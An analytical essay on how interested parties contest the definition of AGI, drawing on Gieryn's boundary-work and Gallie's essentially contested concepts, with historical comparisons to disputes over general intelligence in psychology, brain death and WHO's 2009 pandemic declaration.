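# Who decides what counts as AGI: how interested parties contest the definition of general intelligence

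## The term AGI and the sociology of definitions

The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers contrast it with "narrow" AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or translating text. People in the field agree on this rough description but differ over which tasks matter, which humans to compare a machine with, and whether to judge a system by what it can do or by how it learned to do it.

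In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man named a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test. Later that month Google DeepMind launched an institute to study what follows AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company believed AGI was close.

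Others say AGI arrived years earlier, or that it has not arrived at all. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since its early days, told Musser that today's machines still fall short, since a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. In Musser's account, the two men largely agree on what the models can do but disagree on whether it counts as AGI.

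Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested this more systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under six positions from the literature. The claim held under a definition based only on performance, but not under three others. An economic definition gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the last position does not give yes-or-no verdicts. He chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to challenge and some may be out of date, but the disagreement among them is harder to dismiss.

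This disagreement matters largely because agreements depend on the word. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract as an event that changed their rights, and companies have made safety pledges that depend on it. Whoever settles the definition therefore also decides when money changes hands or a safety duty takes effect. Do the proposed definitions follow the interests of the people who propose them?

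### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a conference paper warning about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would make an armed peace between equal powers unstable, because each side would fear falling behind in a military build-up that ran without human workers. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine, analysing intelligence or planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could do the work.

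Gubrud's definition closely fits his argument. He feared a war machine that could run without people, so he defined AGI by its ability to replace them and left consciousness out. Yet he was warning against the technology, not selling it. People generally define terms to suit their purposes, so a definition that suits its author's purpose is weak evidence of self-interest.

The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he knew would be controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but he preferred it to "strong AI", the label used by the inventor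 and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Calling other people's systems "weak" by contrast seemed needlessly insulting, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

He acknowledged the new name's weak points, writing that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

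A conference named after the term was held in Memphis on 1–3 March 2008. Williams (2007) circulated the call for papers in *CFP*, a message to a researchers' mailing list. The call opened with a short history of AI, in which researchers set out to build thinking machines, found the task very difficult, and turned to specific problems in narrow domains. The fuller text in ConfIDent's *AGI 2008*, an entry in a database of academic meetings, calls for a return from "narrow AI" to the original goals. A press release that a blogger reposted as *taking ai to next level* (2008) put the attendance at 100 researchers, most of them with doctorates.

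So the "G" set a small group apart from the mainstream, more politely than "Real AI" would have, and implied that most of the profession had given up its original aim. The separation was never complete. AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, cooperated in the Memphis meeting, and dblp's *AGI 2008* lists papers on search optimisation and on reasoning with prioritised data that would have fitted in at an ordinary AI conference. The two groups differed at least partly in what they were willing to say they were trying to build. In the announcement of the next meeting, ILLC's *2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*, the organisers called theirs the only major conference series devoted wholly to intelligence at the human level and beyond.

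People who spoke openly about AGI used to lose some standing. Goertzel told Musser that a person who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". A profile on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, hesitating on stage in August 2010 just before he said "AGI". Within sixteen years, chief executives were using the outsiders' term to describe their products, and using it could attract investment.

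### Four families of definition

The definitions now in circulation fall into four families, according to what each one measures.

Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. The best known comes from the Charter, the statement of principles OpenAI published in 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). This excludes systems that only equal human workers and those that beat them only under close supervision, and it doesn't count unpaid work such as caring for a relative. It also leaves open whether "most" is measured by hours, wages or number of occupations, and a system could qualify by one measure but not another. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a measure that is easier to apply, the fraction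 of human jobs that a program can perform acceptably, which is a much lower bar than outperforming humans.

A second family of definitions is based on the breadth of cognitive abilities. Aguilera Briones describes a proposal by thirty-three authors who defined AGI as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult across the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities in psychology. When they tested existing models, they found a "jagged" profile, strong on tasks that drew on stored knowledge and critically deficient in forming long-term memories. Under an economic definition, a firm might work around that weakness with a database, but under this one the model still fails that part of the test.

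François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, rejects performance as the measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, and he tries to measure this with his ARC-AGI puzzles. By this definition, a model could do the work of an entire office and still score badly if it needed a million examples to learn what a new clerk learns from three. Bach's complaint about reading the whole internet is similar.

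Formal measures, the fourth family, do not use human tasks. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test, included in the AGI Society's comparison, that scores how well an agent adapts across interactive environments generated by a procedure. They designed it for agents of very different speeds and levels of ability. Such a test can rank machines, animals and people on one scale, but the scale has no natural point at which AGI begins, so somebody has to choose one. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

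Sorting definitions by what they measure leaves out some disputes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that definitions also differ on whether AGI needs a body. The test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, for example, requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. Two definitions from the same family can also differ, because a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", Aguilera Briones's example, doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help and effort to allow.

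### Boundary-work

Many definitions of AGI are defensible, so logic alone cannot explain why a given person chooses one of them. Sociologists met the same problem in disputes over the word "science". Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else; Karl Popper, for instance, proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by evidence. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people draw the line in practice even though philosophers have not settled the question. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and America's National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. He therefore studied how scientists themselves draw the line in public when authority or money depends on it. He called this boundary-work, by which he meant attributing selected characteristics to science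 in order to set it apart from a rival activity.

His main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few posts and poor facilities. Two groups stood in his way. The clergy held authority over explanations of nature and influence over universities, and against them Tyndall presented science as useful, empirical and ready to submit to tests. Engineers had built the steam engine and the telegraph with little apparent help from scientists, and against them he presented science as theoretical and pursued for its own sake, asking what practical value anyone found in Homer's *Iliad*. The two descriptions conflict, but each suited its audience. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists would recover the cost of useful research from their profits, so scientists asking for public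 money needed an argument other than usefulness.

In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, both sides of the dispute over phrenology claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. George Combe, their champion in the city, told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves. The anatomists and their allies replied that only trained specialists could judge, and that Combe's theory was too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted him, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science rather than an exact one. Edinburgh University denied Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists later absorbed some of phrenology's ideas but did not accept the phrenologists into their field.

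The last case was only a year old when Gieryn wrote. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American research, and the Department of Defense had blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied in 1982 that basic research in universities contributed very little to the leak of military technology, and that the government should leave it unrestricted. This argument relied on a sharp distinction between basic and applied science, which the panel blurred when it argued that university research was essential to technical progress and deserved more money.

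Gieryn drew three uses of boundary-work from these cases. Tyndall was expanding scientists' authority into territory that others held. The anatomists were expelling rivals to keep authority for themselves. The academy's panel was protecting its profession's autonomy by placing the blame for leaks elsewhere.

Gieryn drew on two sociological explanations of ideology. "Interest" theories, which go back to Karl Marx, treat ideologies as weapons in a struggle for advantage. "Strain" theories, associated with Talcott Parsons, treat them as responses to conflicting demands that people cannot escape. Gieryn thought he needed both. Science really is both pure and applied, both theoretical and empirical, and these strains give its defenders several truthful descriptions to choose from, with interest guiding the choice. He concluded that nobody could accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of "bad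 faith".

The account applies fairly well to AGI. Earning power, breadth, quick learning and adaptability are all real aspects of intelligence, and a company can stress the one that suits it without saying anything false. But Tyndall and Combe both wanted their work to count as science, whereas a company may want its system to count as AGI when it is raising money and not to count when reaching AGI would put it at a disadvantage under a contract.

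### Essentially contested concepts

Gieryn explains why people choose different definitions, but not why they never stop arguing about them. *Essentially Contested Concepts*, by the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), offers a reason. Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no official judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed and another on direction, and the champions are whichever side plays the game best. Every team's supporters call their own side the champions and have respectable reasons for doing so. They all understand the word but disagree about what playing well consists of, so more matches will not settle the dispute.

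Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice worked in much this way, and he gave conditions for recognising such concepts. The term must praise an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently, and it must be open to changing unpredictably. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the term, and must defend that use against theirs.

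AGI fits these conditions fairly well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that "intelligence" is both a descriptive and an evaluative term, and that AGI is therefore one too. The four families in effect rank the parts differently. The achievement has also proved open to revision. Musser recalls that after machines won at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, while the leading AI companies now try to remove it.

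Two further conditions separate a contested concept from a word that people simply use for different things. All parties must accept the authority of a common exemplar, as the teams in Gallie's championship all revere an original way of playing, and it must be plausible that their rivalry maintains or improves the achievement. It is doubtful that AGI meets these conditions. The human mind is the obvious exemplar, but the formal measures don't use it and Goertzel denies that the human level is special. Aguilera Briones leaves the question open, and claims only that better evidence about what machines can do cannot be relied on to end the dispute. That weaker claim seems right, and it is enough to cause trouble for anyone who signs a contract that depends on AGI, because the contract needs a verdict on a particular day and a dispute like Gallie's championship can go on forever without a judge.

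Gallie also warned that people tend to dismiss each side's reasons in an endless practical dispute as rationalisation or special pleading, a habit that an inquiry into interests could easily fall into. He argued that some such disputes are genuine and that the parties sustain them with "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

### Three checks, and what can mislead them

Gieryn's method has a weakness here. In all three of his cases, the boundary suited the people who drew it. An ingenious observer can find an interest behind any definition, including Gubrud's, so a claim that interests shaped a definition of AGI needs a test that could show they did not.

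One test is whether a definition changes when the stakes change. This requires dated texts from before a company signed a contract, after it signed, and after it renegotiated. The main confounder is real change in what AI can do. Someone who thought in 2018 that fluent conversation required general intelligence could learn otherwise from a chatbot that conversed fluently but failed at simple errands. Cases where the stakes changed and the technology did not, or the reverse, are informative but rare, because a company's models and its commercial position tend to improve together.

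Another check is whether parties with opposed stakes define the word in opposite ways, as Combe and the anatomists did with "science". Two signatories to one contract make the best comparison, since they face the same machine at the same time. If both accept the same wording, their interests have little effect on the definition, though they may still affect the question of who applies it. The main confounder is that people join firms whose views they already share. A laboratory full of staff who think AGI is near may have recruited them for that belief, or attracted them by it. What people said before they acquired a stake helps to separate this selection from the stake's influence. Legg proposed the term about eight years before he co-founded DeepMind, so his attachment to it cannot have come from the company.

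The remaining check looks for statements against interest, which are claims that would hurt the speaker if others accepted them. They carry weight because the speaker has a reason not to make them, but it can be hard to tell where a speaker's interest lies. Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark. He has spent decades on his own route to AGI and would lose out if a rival got there first, so this claim is not against his interest, even if his role in spreading the term may make it sound like a reluctant admission. His doubts may still be correct. His remarks on the flaws in the name itself come closer to a statement against interest, although they do him little harm.

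All three checks can give misleading results when a person who gains from a definition also sincerely believes in it, because that person would use the same words whether or not they believed it. The checks can show that a definition follows an interest, or that interest alone cannot explain it, but not what its author believes or whether the definition is good. Aguilera Briones observes that a criterion proposed by someone who profits from it "is not thereby false". He compares it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound and still be a poor choice of public rule.

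## Three earlier disputes: general intelligence in psychology, brain death and pandemic influenza

Long before AGI, psychologists argued over the meaning of intelligence, doctors and lawyers over death, and governments over what counts as an influenza pandemic. People attached consequences to each word while its meaning was still disputed, including class placements in schools, the lawful removal of hearts, and contracts for millions of doses of vaccine. Enough time has passed to see who settled each dispute and whether the settlement lasted.

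### General intelligence in psychology

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this tendency with the correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, took such correlations as evidence of a single ability that every test draws on to some degree, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*. He thought each test also draws on a skill of its own, unrelated to the skills specific to other tests.

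Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, was also concerned about the state of his discipline. His paper opens with sections on the weakness of experimental psychology and its cause, and he presumably saw an objective measure of intelligence as part of the cure. Psychologists first tested people on a mass scale during the First World War, when the US Army used intelligence tests to decide where to place its men. According to History Matters, an educational website on American history, the army's programme gave the profession new credibility.

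Britain's Board of Education then asked a committee how the public education system could use "psychological tests of educable capacity". The board published the committee's report, Hadow (1924), but took care not to endorse its conclusions. In the United States, the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the army tests in a series of essays. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) warned readers against treating a test score like a measurement made with a ruler. He argued that people know how to isolate length, whether in soldiers or bricks, and that the testers had done nothing comparable for intelligence. Yet he accepted in *The Abuse Of The Tests* (1922) that the tests might be a considerable help in sorting children into classes, so at least part of his objection was to calling them intelligence tests.

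Edwin Boring, an experimental psychologist at Harvard, supplied the best-known definition in his 1923 article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*: "Intelligence is what the tests test." In the article, the line is a limit on what psychologists may claim, though quoted alone it sounds like a refusal to think about the question. Boring thought psychologists should have picked a technical term, because the everyday meaning of "intelligence" is much broader than anything they measured. Since it was too late for that, he wanted them to claim only what the scores supported until they had better evidence.

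He then applied the limit to a public scare. The army's results put the average "mental age" of Americans at about fourteen, and commentators concluded that they lived in a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Boring answered that only the tested capacity stops growing at about that age, while skill and knowledge keep accumulating. By the same reasoning, he added, Americans were a nation of twenty-year-olds in height. The army had also employed competent surgeons who scored poorly. This comes fairly close to a statement against interest, since a profession that sells tests benefits if the public takes a score as a measure of the whole mind. But Boring's definition favored Spearman's view, because he went on to describe tested intelligence as a "common factor" in many abilities.

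Louis Thurstone, of the University of Chicago, rejected that view in 1938. He had analysed 57 tests and described the results using several separate "primary abilities", such as verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and spatial visualisation, with no general factor above them. An invented example shows how he and Spearman could interpret the same scores differently. Suppose a large group of people take four tests and their scores correlate as follows.

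| | Vocabulary | Reading | Fitting shapes | Using maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Reading | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Fitting shapes | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Using maps | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, which favours Spearman. But the two verbal tests correlate especially strongly with each other, as do the two spatial tests, which favours Thurstone.

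A psychologist describes the table by giving each test a "loading" on each supposed ability, or factor. The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. If there are two unrelated factors, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on the first factor plus the product of their loadings on the second. Here are two sets of loadings for the same four tests.

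| | First description: general | First description: verbal against spatial | Second description: verbal | Second description: spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Reading | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Fitting shapes | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Using maps | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For vocabulary and reading, the first description gives a correlation of 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.50, and the second gives 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.50. For vocabulary and fitting shapes, the first gives 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 and the second gives 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15. Both descriptions also give exactly the right correlations for the remaining four pairs. So one psychologist can report a general factor that contributes to every test and a smaller factor that separates verbal people from spatial ones, while another can report two independent abilities and no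 general factor. Further testing of these correlations will not show that either is wrong.

Both descriptions give the same correlations because they differ only in how the axes are drawn. Each test can be plotted as a point, with its verbal loading on one axis and its spatial loading on the other. Turning the axes by about 37 degrees gives every point new coordinates, which are the loadings in the first description (apart from the choice of which end of the second axis to call positive). The correlations depend only on the points' distances from the centre and the angles between them. Turning the axes by any amount doesn't move the points, so the correlations stay the same.

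The data rule out the strictest form of Spearman's theory, in which *g* is the only thing the four tests share. If that were true, multiplying the vocabulary–reading correlation by the shapes–maps correlation would give the same answer as multiplying vocabulary–shapes by reading–maps, but the answers are 0.225 and 0.045. Either a general factor with something added or a set of separate abilities could still explain the correlations in the table.

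Thurstone chose the position of the axes by a rule he called simple structure, under which each test should load heavily on few factors and hardly at all on the others. The second description comes closer to that. Someone who wanted a single number to rank people by, such as an army with a million men to place, would prefer the first, in which the general factor accounts for 73 per cent of what the tests have in common, against 55 per cent for the verbal factor in the second. A careers adviser would have more use for a profile. Both preferences are reasonable, but neither comes from the correlations.

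Holzinger and Harman (1938) reanalysed the correlations among Thurstone's 57 tests by a method that allows for a general factor first and then for narrower group factors. Their group factors matched the abilities Thurstone had described very closely, even though the two analyses differed on whether there was also a general factor.

Psychologists also found a general factor in another way. In the example the verbal and spatial abilities are unrelated, but if psychologists let such abilities correlate, they can look for a broader factor that accounts for the correlations. *Factorial analysis of Thurstone's seven primary abilities* (1943) did this with the scores of 170 first-year engineering students on Thurstone's tests, and found a general factor along with factors for reasoning, verbal ability and, tentatively, memory. Thurstone and his wife Thelma had already found a general factor in eighth-grade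 children. Because Thurstone was known for a theory without a general factor, his finding is better evidence for one than another paper by Spearman would have been.

Psychologists ended the dispute with a convention about measurement. They arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top, and a tester can report whichever level suits the purpose. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), written for the centenary of Spearman's paper, describes a wide consensus on this arrangement. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which one group has since used to define AGI, is a hierarchy of the same kind. The convention has lasted partly because it covers only how to report scores, so both sides can accept it without agreeing on whether *g* is a real property of minds or a convenient summary of test results.

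### Brain death

Doctors once had little reason to ask which organ's failure counted as death, because the brain died within minutes of the heart and lungs stopping. By the 1960s, mechanical respirators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, but American law still counted that patient as alive. In a 1958 case, a car accident had killed a husband at the scene and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. A petitioner argued that the couple had died at the same moment, since neither ever regained consciousness. The Supreme Court of Arkansas treated it as beyond serious argument that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead", and refused to consider medical evidence for the petitioner's claim.

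Heart transplants made the question urgent. Surgeons needed a heart that was still in good condition, and people asked whether the donor was already dead when the surgeon removed it or died because of the removal. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls that Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, persuaded the school's dean early in 1968 to set up a committee. Beecher chaired the committee, whose thirteen members were ten physicians, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. Two of the physicians, Joseph Murray and John Merrill, had been on the team that performed the first successful kidney transplant.

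The committee published its conclusions that August as Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). It began by saying it wanted to make irreversible coma "a new criterion for death", for two reasons. Intensive care sometimes saved the heart but not the brain, which placed a great burden on patients, their families, hospitals and people waiting for beds. Outdated criteria could also cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation.

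To meet the new criteria, a patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement or breathing, and no reflexes. Doctors had to watch for movement for at least an hour, and could test for breathing by switching off the respirator for three minutes. Where the equipment was available, a flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, because either can imitate the condition.

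These criteria describe a coma from which nobody wakes, and the committee was confident that doctors could diagnose one. Calling the patient dead is a further step. The committee reasoned that an organ that can never work again is dead for all practical purposes, and it gave little more argument for treating the death of the brain as the death of the person. Truog points out that this isn't entirely intuitive.

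The committee was clearer about who should decide, calling the judgment "solely a medical issue." It saw no need for new legislation because American courts already treated death as a question of fact on which they consulted doctors. States would have to define death by law only if physicians failed to agree. The committee also cited a 1957 address in which Pope Pius XII acknowledged that fixing the moment of death was outside the Church's competence. In Gieryn's terms, this was boundary-work because the committee kept a question with moral, legal and religious sides within one profession.

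The committee itself said that an interest lay behind this definition. It also tried to limit the influence of that interest by recommending that the doctors who declared death take no part in any later transplant, to avoid "any appearance of self-interest". To protect the doctors, it recommended that they declare the patient dead before turning off the respirator, because under the law at the time they would otherwise be turning it off on a living person.

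Nobody can tell from the document how much the need for organs mattered. A committee worried only about crowded intensive care wards could have written the same criteria. Time magazine reported that the World Medical Association, meeting in Sydney that same week with 212 members from 28 nations, had adopted a remarkably similar guideline, so Harvard's particular circumstances do not explain the result. But doctors everywhere had the same respirators and the same shortage of organs, so the similarity does not show how much each motive mattered. The members in Sydney agreed on the tests but could not agree on a precise definition of death.

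Medical agreement was not enough, and the states legislated. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980; the published version is dated 1981. *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) lists the commission's partners as the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission on medical ethics. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain", including the brain stem. Doctors determine death by accepted medical standards. Most state legislatures have adopted the Act, according to Angelus News, a Catholic news outlet.

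The statute's wording conflicts with the accepted medical standards, though this took time to become obvious. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control how much water the kidneys retain. These patients meet the standards but have not lost all functions of the entire brain, so a doctor who follows the standards can declare dead a patient who is alive on a literal reading of the statute.

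The commission appointed a committee to revise the Act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) set out questions for it, including what to do about the hypothalamus and whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent". The second change would matter because a function has stopped irreversibly only if nothing could bring it back, but it has stopped permanently if it will not come back, perhaps because nobody will try. One draft option dropped the whole-brain requirement and instead listed what doctors test for: permanent coma and permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes.

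That option would have brought the law into line with practice. In a joint submission, the National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops objected that it replaced whole brain death with "partial brain death", and asked the commission to keep the existing wording (NCBC and USCCB, 2023). Disability organisations and right-to-life groups also sent comments, according to a list of exhibits in the Bopp Law Firm's *Uniform Determination of Death Act*. The two sides had opposed aims, and each preferred the wording that suited its own. The draft option would have secured the diagnoses that hospitals already make, and with them the supply of organs, while the existing wording gives objectors grounds to challenge those diagnoses.

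The commission debated the draft in Honolulu in July 2023, and the committee then stopped work. Heartland Daily News reported that the committee's leaders had emailed participants to say they would schedule no further drafting meetings for the time being. In *By Statute or by Common Law?*, the same three people, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), described the effort as paused. The commentary *The Enigma of Brain Death* offers an explanation. The drafters of the original Act relied on evidence that the brain coordinates the rest of the body and that the body soon dies without it. During the revision it became clear that this was wrong, and that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Once the commissioners could no longer rely on the biology, they had to argue about what death is, and they could not agree.

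A statute settled this dispute for practical purposes. Hospitals and courts still use its 1981 wording, even though the scientific justification has failed, because nobody has been able to secure the agreement needed to amend it. The law also gives doctors and families an answer when they need one, which the philosophical argument has never done. De Georgia's *History of brain death as death* describes a similar situation internationally, where the diagnosis is widely accepted but many of the old controversies remain unsettled.

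### Pandemic influenza

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its first plan for an influenza pandemic in 1999 and revised it in 2005 and April 2009. The plans divided the approach of a pandemic into numbered phases so that governments would know when to act. In the 2009 version, phase 4 meant that a new virus was spreading between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community. Phase 5 required such outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, also required them in at least one country in another region. The criteria covered where the virus had spread but did not include how ill it made people.

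*The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010) describes "sleeping contracts" between European governments and vaccine makers, which would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic, the top of this scale. Some were signed in 2006 and 2007, after a scare over bird flu. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, was reporting to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators from what were then 47 countries.

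A new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and California in the spring of 2009. WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April and declared phase 6 on 11 June, by which time 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases. The disease turned out to be mild for most people, but it killed an unusual number of the young. Britain's health department at first announced that it expected about 65,000 deaths, but officials had counted 360 by January 2010.

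France ordered 94 million doses of pandemic vaccine and later cancelled 50 million of them. It had vaccinated 5.7 million people by March 2010, and was left with 25 million doses close to expiry and a final bill of €365 million. The investment bank JP Morgan expected manufacturers to make $7 billion to $10 billion in profit from the vaccine. Poland bought almost none. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, told the assembly that the companies had asked two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine and wanted the government to accept full responsibility for side effects.

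Critics then noticed that WHO had changed its description of a pandemic a few weeks before declaring one. Since 2003 its web page on pandemic preparedness had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". On 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter, WHO removed those words. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and former member of the assembly, had proposed the assembly's inquiry under the title "Faked pandemics". He argued that WHO could declare a pandemic only because it had lowered the threshold. WHO replied that it had corrected a loose description and that the definition had never changed.

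Doshi, in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, compared the documents and concluded that each side was partly right. WHO had not changed its formal definition of pandemic influenza, because it had never written one in ten years of planning. It had defined the pandemic phases, and it declared the pandemic by applying those definitions. The deleted sentence played no part in that decision. But WHO had also understated how long the sentence was on its website. It claimed the sentence had been there for some months, when it had been at the top of the page for more than six years.

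Doshi also found a more important change than the one on the web page. The 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of influenza virus. H1N1 was an existing subtype, so the 2009 virus would not have qualified. The April 2009 guidelines required only a new "reassortant", a virus with a new mixture of genes from older ones, which the 2009 virus was. WHO had therefore rewritten its criteria that spring, although they may have been "hard to bend", as it had said in their defence, in June 2009.

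WHO began the revision in November 2007, put a draft on its website for public comment in October 2008 and received more than 600 comments, all before anyone had found the new virus. It therefore cannot have rewritten the criteria to turn swine flu into a pandemic. But the timing does not rule out a more general influence from industry. The sleeping contracts were older than the revision, so vaccine makers already stood to gain from a lower threshold for phase 6 while WHO was deciding where to put it.

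That made it important to know who was advising WHO. The Director-General had declared the pandemic on the advice of an Emergency Committee whose membership WHO kept secret, saying that companies and governments would otherwise put its members under pressure. Flynn thought the public was entitled to know whether the experts had links to vaccine makers, and complained that without names any research depended on investigative journalists. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), the resolution that followed on 24 June, expressed alarm at the conduct of both WHO and European health authorities. WHO released the names on 10 August 2010, the day it declared the pandemic over. Five of the committee's fifteen members, and one adviser, had declared potential conflicts of interest, none of which WHO had considered serious enough to exclude them.

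A committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the affair for WHO. Its May report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found "no evidence of malfeasance". The reviewers questioned staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal documents, and came across no attempt by commercial interests to influence a decision. They added that no critic had produced direct evidence of one. They did fault WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, changing the web page without notice or explanation, keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret and managing conflicts of interest poorly.

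The review has limits as evidence. WHO set it up, and only eight of the Emergency Committee's fifteen members and one adviser answered the reviewers' questions by email. Flynn objected that the committee's chair, John Mackenzie, was one of the reviewers, though Mackenzie left before the review finished.

The best argument against commercial influence is that WHO applied its written criteria for phase 6 later than it might have. If it had wanted to activate the contracts, it could have moved sooner, and some members of the Emergency Committee thought it waited too long. The pressure on record was for delay. Mackenzie told the reviewers that at the World Health Assembly in May several countries had made "quite an impassioned plea" for WHO to hold off until it had good evidence of sustained spread elsewhere. Flynn's own report mentions that China, Britain, Japan and a dozen other governments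 urged caution because they feared a panic. Some member states therefore had reasons to want a high threshold, contrary to the manufacturers' interest in a low one.

Another explanation does not involve money. Health officials had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60 per cent of the people with confirmed infections, and had come to assume that any pandemic would be a catastrophe. The reviewers therefore found the web page's old wording understandable. Doshi was less forgiving. WHO had posted the sentence by early 2003, when doctors knew of only 18 human cases of H5N1, and he thought experts had simply assumed that a pandemic would be severe. He also questioned WHO's defence that severity was never part of the definition. Governments kept special plans for pandemics because they expected something worse than ordinary influenza, and if a pandemic can be mild, it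 is unclear why it should trigger a different response.

The reviewers wanted to keep defining a pandemic by its spread and to measure severity separately. They found the phases "needlessly complex", with more stages than there were different actions to take. Countries had used the phases both to plan ahead and as a signal to act, and some had acted on a global announcement before they had any cases. The reviewers recommended separating the two uses. WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records that the World Health Assembly urged member states to support the review's 15 recommendations. In 2013 WHO replaced the six numbered phases with four named ones (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments. A 2024 amendment to the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares emergencies,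 added a "pandemic emergency", whose definition includes strain on health systems and social disruption as well as spread.

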